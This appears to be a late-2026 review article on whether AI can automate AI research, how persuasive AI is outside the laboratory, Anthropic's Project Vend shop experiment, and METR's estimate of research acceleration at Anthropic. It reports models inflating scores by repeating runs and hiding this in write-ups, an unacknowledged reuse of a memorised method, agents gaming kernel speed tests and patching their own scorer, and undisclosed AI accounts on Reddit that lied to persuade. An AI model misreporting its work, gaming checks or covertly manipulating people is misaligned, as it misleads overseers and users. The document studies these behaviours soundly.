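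The figure of 2.3 is partly indirect, because a direct comparison gives a model no credit for how far it exceeds the expert's final score. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compared Opus 5.5 with an earlier model, Opus 5, compared Opus 5 with the experts, and multiplied the two ratios. Opus 5.5 also refused one of the eight tasks, but leaving that task out for everyone barely changed its result.

The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Diminishing returns can explain the difference. For example, if each doubling of chip time adds 5 points to a score, a researcher who is twice as efficient finishes 5 points higher.

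Efficiency is still valuable when compute is scarce, because a researcher who can learn the same amount with half the chip time effectively has twice as many chips. But Jaffe and Sherburn measured only experiments run one after another on a single chip, while AI companies run many far larger experiments at once.

### Inventing methods

Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI model classify 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. Most either tuned a known recipe or combined published components. Some altered a component, but no submission from the models or the experts contained a new component, so the tasks evidently did not require invention.

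In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested invention directly by asking GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 for a new method of post-training, the further training that follows a language model's main training run. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time. The goal was to match the result of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a published method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on that method, and neither had internet access.

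Sol's method at first seemed to achieve 35% of the human method's improvement, but it made training much slower, and at equal training time the figure fell to 15%. Even this gain seems to have come from copying existing methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave them more chances to get a good score by luck. If a useless method's score varies with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. The models' reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate their scores, and Fable 5 described its extra runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5 mentioned these runs only in passing in its write-up, and Sol did not mention its own.

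Besides lacking ideas, the models had trouble making the human method work. Newer models had probably seen it in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method from memory, without acknowledging this, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 also tried the method but gave up after several failed experiments, and Fable 5 fell short even when Owen and Bye gave it the paper.

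The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because it uses a human method that succeeded, and most human attempts at a new training method probably fail too. The comparison also covers only one invention.

AI does better at devising methods when it can test each attempt quickly. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and flattery, out of a model. Each attempt took about half an hour of training on one chip, and public benchmarks measured the result. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not help.

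### Judging results

Kirgis and colleagues asked researchers who wrote the two unpublished papers to grade the agents' work as conference reviewers would. On a scale from 1 to 6, the study of personas got a 2 and the other got a 1, both clear rejections. The agents had started with hypotheses much like the researchers' own, but they tested them on small or artificial datasets, got disappointing results and abandoned the most ambitious hypotheses within ten hours. They then presented these weak tests as findings and finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

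The agents sent their drafts to an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper. In 15 rounds it never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same problems as the human authors. The agents responded by adding caveats rather than designing better experiments. AI may therefore be better at recognising weak research than at avoiding it, in which case developers could use AI reviewers to train better AI researchers. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have given the same verdicts.

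The human graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Bias probably doesn't explain such low grades, though, because the AI reviewer largely agreed with them. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the studies with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, the model failed in much the same ways.

Models also had trouble judging results on TasteVal's well-defined tasks. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result.

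Researchers also have to judge which projects are worth starting. In Anthropic's TASTE benchmark, which is separate from TasteVal, models choose between proposals for AI safety research. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with the benchmark's answers 77% of the time. Fable 5, the best model tested, chose the benchmark's answer 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The benchmark has only 92 pairs of proposals, so Fable 5's score has a margin of error of about 10 points.

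### The same model on two kinds of task

The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which was 0.84 times as efficient as the best expert attempts in TasteVal, a difference that was not statistically significant. An older or weaker model therefore can't explain the agents' failure. The difference between the tasks more likely explains it. TasteVal gives the researcher a problem and a quick, reliable score for each attempt, while Kirgis and colleagues gave the agents only a question, so the agents had to decide what would count as a good answer.

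Jaffe and Sherburn partly tested this explanation by hiding the scoring rule in four of their tasks. Opus 5's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts Opus 5 was compared with had all known the rule. A similar loss would take Opus 4.8 from 0.84 to about 0.4, which would make it a slow but not hopeless researcher. The missing score is therefore probably only part of the explanation. The agents also had to manage a six-day project and decide when to abandon a line of research.

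The models gave up too early and ignored their reviewers even though no outside constraint forced them to, so these failures are weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do. They are more informative about the early part of Bostrom's scenario, in which a system has to become better than its programmers at AI design as a whole. In these experiments, AI did well mainly where people had already decided how to measure progress.

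### Systems that modify AI systems

Once someone has defined a score, an AI system can look for improvements to AI programs by itself. It repeats four steps:

1. Propose: a model reads a program and its past results, and writes a change.
2. Run: the changed program attempts a set of tasks.
3. Check: another program scores the results.
4. Keep: if the change passes, the new version becomes available for further changes.

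At the checking step, luck can make a useless change look like an improvement. If a system tries 99 useless changes, the best will still typically score about 2.5 standard deviations above average. Researchers therefore need to test the final version on tasks that weren't used to choose it.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes a family of systems inspired by Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for real AI systems, so in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested each change instead. Their system changes the program around the language model, which contains the model's instructions and tools, and leaves the model itself unchanged.

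The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of coding agents. In each round it picks agents to edit their own code, favouring those with high scores and few working descendants. Any new agent that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent, because a later change might build on it.

After 80 rounds, the success rate on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 20% to 50%. The useful changes included a tool for editing part of a file instead of replacing all of it, and a routine for making several attempts and choosing the best. The final agent scored 28.9% on Polyglot, a programming benchmark it had not practised on, compared with 14.2% for the original agent. An agent developed on Polyglot improved only from 20% to 24.5% on SWE-bench. These results on unseen tasks are important because the model that suggested changes could see SWE-bench's hidden tests, although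 it was told to suggest only general improvements.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of loop to an agent that does AI research. In AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI, an outer agent rewrites an inner agent, which then works on problems such as training a model or designing a search procedure. Every version gets the same budget in dollars, so a higher score can't come from spending more. AIDE² keeps a rewrite only if it raises the inner agent's score on data withheld from the inner agent.

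In eight days, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and kept seven, which raised the score from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. On four benchmarks not used in the selection, the final version did at least as well as the engineers' agent. One of them covered weather forecasting, which none of the original tasks did. The final version also gave the model far less text at each step, up to about 50 times less, which left more of the budget for further attempts. But Srikanth and colleagues could not tell which changes produced the gains.

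A loop that selects for high scores might also select for cheating. To check this, Srikanth and colleagues had the agents speed up kernels, small programs that do the basic calculations on AI chips. The agents saw only a kernel's speed in an isolated test. The researchers then measured how much of the speedup remained when the kernel ran in a real training run. The original agent gamed the test in 55% of 38 cases, the engineers' agent in 39%, and the final version in 32%. The loop reduced cheating although it wasn't designed to, but the final rate is still high.

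The final version of the agent also patched one of the programs used to score it, which had crashed on every test whenever a single test failed. The fix was legitimate, but an agent that can change its scoring program might also be able to corrupt it.

All the tasks in these two loops have automatic scores, which long-term strategy lacks.

### OpenAI's self-improvement index

OpenAI combines several measures of AI research skill into what it calls a recursive self-improvement (RSI) index. According to The Decoder, the index covers debugging research systems, speeding up kernels and training methods, running machine-learning experiments, and improving another model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 16.2 points higher on the index than GPT-5.5.

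The tests are internal, so outsiders can't check the tasks, how OpenAI weights them or what a human researcher would score. This makes the 16.2-point increase hard to interpret. If there were four equally weighted kinds of task, a gain of 65 points on one kind and none on the others would produce about the same overall increase. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), none of the GPT-5.6 models reaches the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

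OpenAI also announced that Sol had helped post-train Luna, a smaller model, saving the company's researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues note that the 81-page system card does not mention this. Luna scores lower than Sol on the index, so Sol did not help produce a better AI researcher than itself.

### Repeated and recursive improvement

In recursive self-improvement, each improved version of a system must be better at making the next improvement. A system can improve many times without getting better at this, for example when a separate agent built by engineers makes every change and that agent stays the same. Researchers can test whether a new version is better at making improvements by giving it and the old version the same program to improve and the same budget, then comparing the results.

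The engineers' agent made all the changes in AIDE²'s eight-day run, so the run did not test recursion, despite the paper's title. Srikanth and colleagues then ran a separate "ignition test", in which either that agent or one of the improved versions made the changes. Each did three runs of 50 steps from the same starting point. The average final scores were almost identical, at 0.780 for the improved version and 0.782 for the engineers' agent. The improved version got close to its final score after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the engineers' agent, but Srikanth and colleagues considered three runs too few to show a real difference.

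The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closer to passing. Zhang and colleagues compared it with one version in which the original agent made every change and another that kept no archive of earlier agents.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent, before any changes | 20% | 14% |
| Agents modify themselves | 50% | 38% |
| Original agent makes every change | 39% | 28% |
| Agents modify themselves, no archive | 23% | 14% |

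Agents that modified themselves made more progress than the original agent did, and 51% of the new agents they produced could still edit code, compared with 33% of those the original agent produced. This is evidence that the improved agents were better at making improvements.

However, the original agent could edit a file only by replacing the whole file. An agent with a better editing tool will be better at rewriting its own code, but it can gain this advantage only once. The rule for choosing which agents to modify also stayed the same, as did the model that suggested changes. The study therefore passes the test over a short stretch from a weak starting point, but it doesn't show that the advantage would keep growing.

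Other systems aim more directly at recursive self-improvement. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which the survey also describes, chooses agents by how well their descendants do, rather than only by their own scores. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) mentions two others, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can edit the procedure they use to make changes. But *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a November review, concludes that no study of AI research agents has yet shown progress on research tasks leading to lasting gains in both research ability and the process that improves it.

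Even a system that passed the test for recursion would improve more slowly over time if the difficulty of finding improvements grew faster than its ability to find them.

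## Persuasion and business management outside the laboratory

Persuasion depends on other people's willingness to take part in a way that AI research doesn't. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI could out-persuade champion debaters, but they had paid thousands of people to take part in the conversations. Outside the laboratory, most people never start such a conversation, and those who do can leave at any time.

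### Eight weeks with a persuasive chatbot

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran the experiment closest to ordinary use, reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot with web search, voice and a phone app, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. For the first four weeks, everyone used an ordinary version so that they would get used to it and trust it. Velez and colleagues then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups and paid them to have at least ten conversations a week.

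| Group | For eight weeks | In the final survey |
|---|---|---|
| Stealth | A chatbot that slipped in arguments against the user's view | A chat about autumn |
| Single conversation | The ordinary chatbot | One openly persuasive chat |
| Control | The ordinary chatbot | A chat about autumn |

The arguments were about universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. Velez and colleagues chose it because few Americans have firm views on it and it fits easily into conversations about jobs and money. The stealth chatbot could bring up the topic at most once in a conversation, and only where it seemed natural.

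Eight weeks of this moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. In a yes-or-no vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the shifts would be about 1 and 21 percentage points. The 1-point shift has a confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect could be zero.

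Part of the difference arose because 40% of the stealth group never encountered the subject. The chatbot raised it in about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks the subject had reached only a third of the group, so the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's home screen.

Being in the stealth group raised the chance of receiving an argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the instruction changed nothing for anyone else, the effect on the people who did receive an argument was the average effect divided by that share, 0.034/0.51, or about 0.07 standard deviations. The instruction's limited reach therefore explains a factor of about two, leaving a factor of about five unexplained.

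Timing may explain another factor of two. The survey measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but most of the stealth arguments were days or weeks old when people took the survey. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before the survey, the estimated effect of receiving an argument was 0.14. That estimate is uncertain, and these people may have differed from the rest in other ways.

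The remaining difference probably comes from the arguments themselves. In a typical stealth conversation, the sentences that named basic income totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open one. Repetition did not make up for this. Participants were divided into thirds by how many openings their earlier conversations had offered. The top third received 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the bottom third, but their views moved no further.

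Hidden instructions worked better when people were already discussing the subject. In a separate test during the first month, Velez and colleagues paid participants to talk about social media with a chatbot secretly instructed to favour it. The conversations shifted attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later.

The stealth group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, and was slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company wanting a larger effect would have to argue more openly, which would risk exposure and lost customers. But the instruction they gave the chatbot was deliberately restrained, and a company could also train its model to persuade. Unlike a company's users, the participants also knew they were in a study.

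### From a conversation to a vote

Political scientists divide persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. In practice, a persuader has to get someone's attention, keep them talking and earn some trust. The change of mind then has to last, and the person has to act on it. Laboratory experiments largely remove the need to get people's attention and keep them talking, because participants have already agreed to take part.

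Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tested those two steps on social media. They ran an advertisement on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to chat with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 102 wrote at least one message and 73 wrote at least two.

Campaigns that have used AI to text voters report similar rates. In a 2026 Wisconsin court race, the group Defend Our Courts told Wisconsin Public Radio that its AI assistant had texted more than 1.1 million people and that over 10,000 had responded. CMOtech reported two vendors' figures for a campaign in Washington. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a midterm campaign in which 10 to 20% of the people who responded stayed engaged for an hour or more.

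| Outreach | People reached | Share who responded |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisement offering $1 | 8,253 | 1.2% |
| Texts in the Wisconsin court race | 1.1 million | 0.9% |
| Texts in the Washington campaign | 71,000 | 2% |
| Texts in the midterm campaign | Not given | 1.7% |

If a campaign texted a million voters and got the same response as the midterm campaign, about 17,000 people would reply, and 1,700 to 3,400 of them would stay for an hour. In the experiment before the 2024 presidential election, about one in 25 Americans changed their stated voting intention. At that rate, the long conversations would win roughly 70 to 140 votes. Shorter exchanges might add some votes, but some would be lost as the persuasive effect faded.

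Chen and colleagues nonetheless estimated that AI would be cheaper than advertising, at $48 to $74 per vote compared with $100 for YouTube video advertisements. The comparison depends almost entirely on their assumption that a chatbot would work as well in the real world as in their experiments, while a video would keep only 1% of its experimental effect. That 1% was the lowest guess among the 12 experts they asked. The median guess was 14%, which would cut the cost per vote for video to about $7.

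They were more pessimistic about scale, estimating that showing the paid advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. The chatbots in their experiments ran on Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet and were about as persuasive as the videos. A better model would win more votes per conversation, but the test gave no evidence that more people would reply to it.

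Less is known about how trust affects persuasion. During the first month of the eight-week experiment, participants' average trust in the chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. The stealth arguments later shifted the views of people who trusted it by 0.060 standard deviations and those of other participants by 0.021, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

### Whether the effects have appeared

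Tadepalli argues that if campaigns and intelligence agencies had superhuman persuasion, the effects should be visible, and that they aren't. Tadepalli draws on the 2026 midterm elections, foreign influence operations and everyday experience of social media.

In the midterms, campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90% of this and lost heavily. If the advertisements had caused a late swing, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but in key races the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points.

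These election results are weak evidence about AI persuasion. The laboratory results that impressed people came from conversations, not from advertisements, AI-generated or otherwise. Many factors also decide a national election, and a four-point polling error would hide a one-point effect. The results can rule out only an overwhelming effect, which hardly anyone had claimed.

The influence operations are a somewhat better test, because the people behind them were willing to lie. OpenAI's first report on them covered five operations that had used its models. None scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread, and many faked engagement by having ChatGPT reply to their own posts. But OpenAI can only report the operations it catches, and these mostly wrote posts that failed to attract an audience.

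The response rates are Tadepalli's best evidence because they directly measure whether people respond, a step that laboratory experiments skip. Tadepalli also sees persuasion as a rare hard-to-score task where people can compare test scores with real results, and hopes to learn from it whether AI will do well at other such tasks, including AI research. But the response rates suggest that the campaigns' chatbots failed mostly because strangers ignored them. An AI doing research doesn't need strangers to answer its messages, so the chatbots' failure is a poor guide to how well it would do.

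Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, reached a similar view for the research group Forethought. Linch defines persuasion broadly, to include building relationships, seizing attention, deceiving people and shaping what whole groups believe. By that definition, Linch estimates, with moderate uncertainty, that current AI's ability is between that of the median person and that of the median professional, such as a salesperson or diplomat at work. Linch bases this estimate more on an overall impression of real-world effects than on the experiments.

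This definition is closer to Bostrom's social manipulation than anything the experiments measured, so the lower rating may well be right. However, a system's real effects depend on how many people use it and what they use it for, as well as on its skill. Linch also notes that published experiments lag behind the newest models and may not show everything those models can do.

Simon (2026), who studies AI's effects on society at Oxford, thinks that being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention, and that changing an established view is harder still. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, he expects these difficulties to limit good uses of persuasive AI, such as helping people quit smoking, as much as bad ones. He also separates persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect, from manipulation, which deceives them. Bostrom's scenario involves manipulation,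 and a liar has more ways of getting attention than an honest campaigner does.

### Where effects could be hard to see

One reply to all three is that adoption has barely begun. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reported that campaigns were still experimenting with AI text conversations in late October 2026. This explains why the total effect is small, but not why so few recipients answered the texts.

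Covert persuasion is also hard to observe. Velez and colleagues barely detected the stealth chatbot's effect even with 2,566 survey responses and a control group, which real elections don't have. Looking for persuasive language wouldn't help much. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated everyday conversations with five models, none of which had instructions to persuade in this part of the study. They classified 7,654 of the 7,657 replies as containing at least one persuasive technique, most often an appeal to logic. The figure for human replies to similar questions was 63%. An auditor would have to check which side the arguments favour, for instance by asking a chatbot the same questions every week and watching for a change.

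At least one covert attempt at AI persuasion outside the laboratory seems to have worked. In *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), researchers ran undisclosed AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. According to Linch, the accounts changed minds more often than about 98% of users. They lied freely to do this, and one posed as a trauma counsellor. But the forum's members had asked for arguments, so the accounts already had their attention.

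Many people now give chatbots their attention without being asked. In the week before the midterms, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that millions of Americans were turning to AI for election information, and that some chatbots got voting facts wrong and recommended candidates. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September, when 0.51% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and 0.01% asked whom to vote for. They take this as a sign that such openings for persuasion are rare. But at those rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a week would have 510,000 about elections and 10,000 requests for a recommendation. Those 10,000 requests would equal the number of replies the Wisconsin group got from over a million texts.

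The effects of AI persuasion may appear first in fraud, which can be profitable even at a very low success rate. If a million messages bring 10,000 replies, and one in a hundred people who reply pays $1,000, the fraudster takes $100,000, whereas winning the votes of the same hundred people would rarely decide an election. But victims often can't tell whether a person or a program wrote to them, so total fraud losses don't show how much AI contributed, or whether it contributed skill or only cheap labour.

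Companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, are another likely place for AI persuasion to work. Their users return willingly and confide in them, so the chatbots already have their attention and trust. The eight-week experiment is a weak guide to what such a chatbot could do, because participants had used theirs for only a month, mostly as an assistant.

### Whether a stronger system would get more attention

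A model can't solve the attention problem just by arguing better, because people who don't reply never see the arguments. A much more capable system might get attention in other ways, by being so useful that people consult it every day or by influencing what else they read. The forum post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a system that influences a person's allies and social media feeds as well as the person directly. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools* adds that many persuasion strategies work only after a lot of refinement on similar targets. No human has enough conversations for that refinement, but an AI might have millions. Both arguments are plausible, but no measurements support them.

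Low response rates also make covert recruitment harder. If 1% of people reply to a stranger's message, and one in 10,000 of those would agree to help, a system has to contact about a million people to find one accomplice. It could shorten the search by studying people first and approaching only those who seem likely to help.

### A shop run by Claude

A shopkeeper has less trouble getting attention, because customers come to the shop. In Project Vend, an experiment in spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers through the office's messaging system, while people from Andon Labs did the physical work.

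Claudius lost money. It was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, but it bargained badly. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, and Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. It also told some customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist.

Customers regularly talked Claudius into discounts. It offered Anthropic employees 25% off, although they were nearly all of its customers. On a drink that costs $2 and sells for $2.50, that discount turns a 50-cent profit into a loss of about 12 cents. When someone pointed out the problem, Claudius evidently followed the reasoning and announced that it would end the discounts, but within days it was offering them again.

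The second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, went much better. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, had better tools for tracking stock and customers, and opened shops in New York and London. Losing weeks became rare. Anthropic credited much of the improvement to procedures, such as making Claudius check prices and delivery times before it answered a request. A second AI agent, appointed as chief executive to impose discipline, helped less because it approved most of the requests for lenient treatment it received.

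Better models, better tools and stricter procedures were introduced at about the same time, so the improvement can't be credited to any one of them. No human shopkeeper ran the same shop for comparison. The customers were also unusual, since many enjoyed trying to trick the AI. When journalists at The Wall Street Journal tested a version in their newsroom, they persuaded it to give away most of its stock, including a PlayStation, and it ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

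These models are old by late 2026 standards, and newer ones earn far more in simulated vending businesses. Claudius also lost money through its own mistakes, whereas the campaigns' problem was that people didn't reply to their texts. Anthropic suspected that training models to be helpful had made Claudius too willing to please its customers. Developers can change that training, so Claudius's losses are weak evidence about how a stronger system would do business.

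## The measured speed of research inside AI companies

Anthropic uses Claude far more in its own research than it did in the shops. Engineers direct and review the model's research work. Controlled experiments can show that a model chooses small experiments well, but measuring how much it speeds up a whole company requires examining the company's own records.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed public examination is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR studied Anthropic's internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about 15 of its employees. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time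 staff.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes METR's access as "employee-like", but the access had limits. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests and that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, and it disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from the company.

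Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Well-specified tasks have a clear goal and a result that a program or another language model can grade.

### The index behind the estimate

The public part of the evidence is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR fitted one straight line to the scores from before October 2025 and another to the scores after it. The second line rises 1.9 times as fast as the first (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, Anthropic would make about two years' worth of its earlier progress in one year.

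The result depends on when the faster growth is taken to have begun. The forum post *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes Anthropic's own estimates from spring 2026. If the change came with Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a factor of 1.86. If it came with the next model, Opus 4.6, growth rose from 15.7 points a year to 67.4, a factor of 4.28. The second figure rests largely on a single jump of about eight points in the two months between Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, which is a poor basis for a yearly rate.

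METR had more data because it could include models that Anthropic had never released, dating each by the day most employees got access to it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that including these models raised an earlier estimate of about 1.7 to 1.9 and made a lasting change look more likely than a single jump with Mythos Preview.

The confidence interval is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable choices in the analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fit the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. The result depends heavily on assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks, because an index point has no natural size. The farther apart the hardest tasks are assumed to lie on the scale, the more points a model gains by solving a few more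 of them.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR said the gap could exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

Faster progress can have causes other than faster research, such as a company training its models on more computers. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not other causes such as hiring. One researcher said people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

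METR guessed that factors other than AI played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025, and that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of it. If the speed of progress has doubled from 1 to 2, AI contributed 0.8 of the increase and other factors 0.2. Without AI the speed would be 1.2, so AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposed a different cause in a November 2026 comment on the discussion thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. Progress at OpenAI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models that reason at length before they answer. Nobody credited coding agents for the speedup, because they were not yet good enough. The progress of Anthropic's models also roughly doubled in speed, but not until late 2025. On this account, Anthropic got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning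 (training by reward for success) about a year after OpenAI.

This explanation fits the public data well. It would also account for the figure of 1.4, because an industry that had already sped up in 2024 would show a smaller change in 2025. A late arrival of reinforcement learning is consistent with METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025. The disagreement is about why progress has stayed fast since then, and on that question METR relied on evidence that outsiders cannot see.

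Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The missing material includes intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how fast algorithms were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could say where a removal mattered, but it acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. It also wrote that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

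Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Staff did not agree on the amount. Some public evidence therefore supports the doubling, but the 80% figure is an informed guess that nobody outside the company can check.

### Anthropic's own reports

In May, METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. It objected that Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey with coarse questions and had counted one missing answer as negative. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before it could do all of it.

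In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had become less confident in this judgement because models had begun to score too high on its most concrete tests for the tests to register further gains. Brinsa describes a less reassuring private version of the report, with a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

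METR judged that Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

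The difference between a factor of 1.9 and 2.1 matters mainly because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at 2. The threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the change is plausibly due to AI rather than compute or other inputs. In its filing for a share offering, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the hidden evidence, thinks it already has. The answer depends partly on how one reads the policy, because if progress has doubled but only 80% of the acceleration is due to AI, AI alone has not doubled it.

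### Cotra's arithmetic

If AI has roughly doubled the speed of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) works out how much more in three steps.

The first step separates software from hardware. Models improve because companies train them with more compute and because better methods get more out of each unit of compute. Suppose that compute and software each used to add 5 points a year to a capability index, for a total of 10. If the total rises to 20 and compute still adds 5, software has to add 15, three times as much as before. If software had supplied two thirds of the earlier progress, the same doubling would require it to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra used a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it. The calculation assumes that growth in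 training compute has not changed, which METR's finding supports.

The second step goes from software to labour. Cotra assumed that labour and compute for experiments matter equally and combine so that

speed of software progress ∝ √(labour × compute for experiments)

With the same compute, doubling the speed of software progress requires 2² = 4 times as much effective labour, and tripling it requires 3² = 9 times as much. These figures depend heavily on the assumption that labour and compute are equally important, which gives labour an exponent of one half. If the exponent were one third, the figures would be 8 and 27.

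The third step allows for ideas getting harder to find. A company that makes faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster. Suppose a company used to need 30% more research labour each year to keep up its pace, and got it by hiring. At three times the pace, it needs 1.3³, or about 2.2, times as much labour after a year. Hiring still supplies only 1.3 times as much, so the boost from AI has to grow by a factor of about 1.7 over the year, for example from sixfold to tenfold. This example leaves out compute, but it shows why Cotra put the boost needed today at perhaps tenfold, while calling that figure very uncertain.

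A tenfold boost in this sense is as if each researcher lived through ten days for every day that passed outside. This differs from having ten times as many staff, and Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved such a boost by hiring any number of people.

Each step magnifies errors from the previous one. The table starts from four possible values for the overall acceleration and rests on the assumptions that software previously supplied half of all progress and that labour and compute matter equally.

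| Overall progress | Software progress | Effective labour, before ideas get harder to find |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times as fast | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.4 times as fast | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 2 times as fast | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times as fast | 5 times | 25 times |

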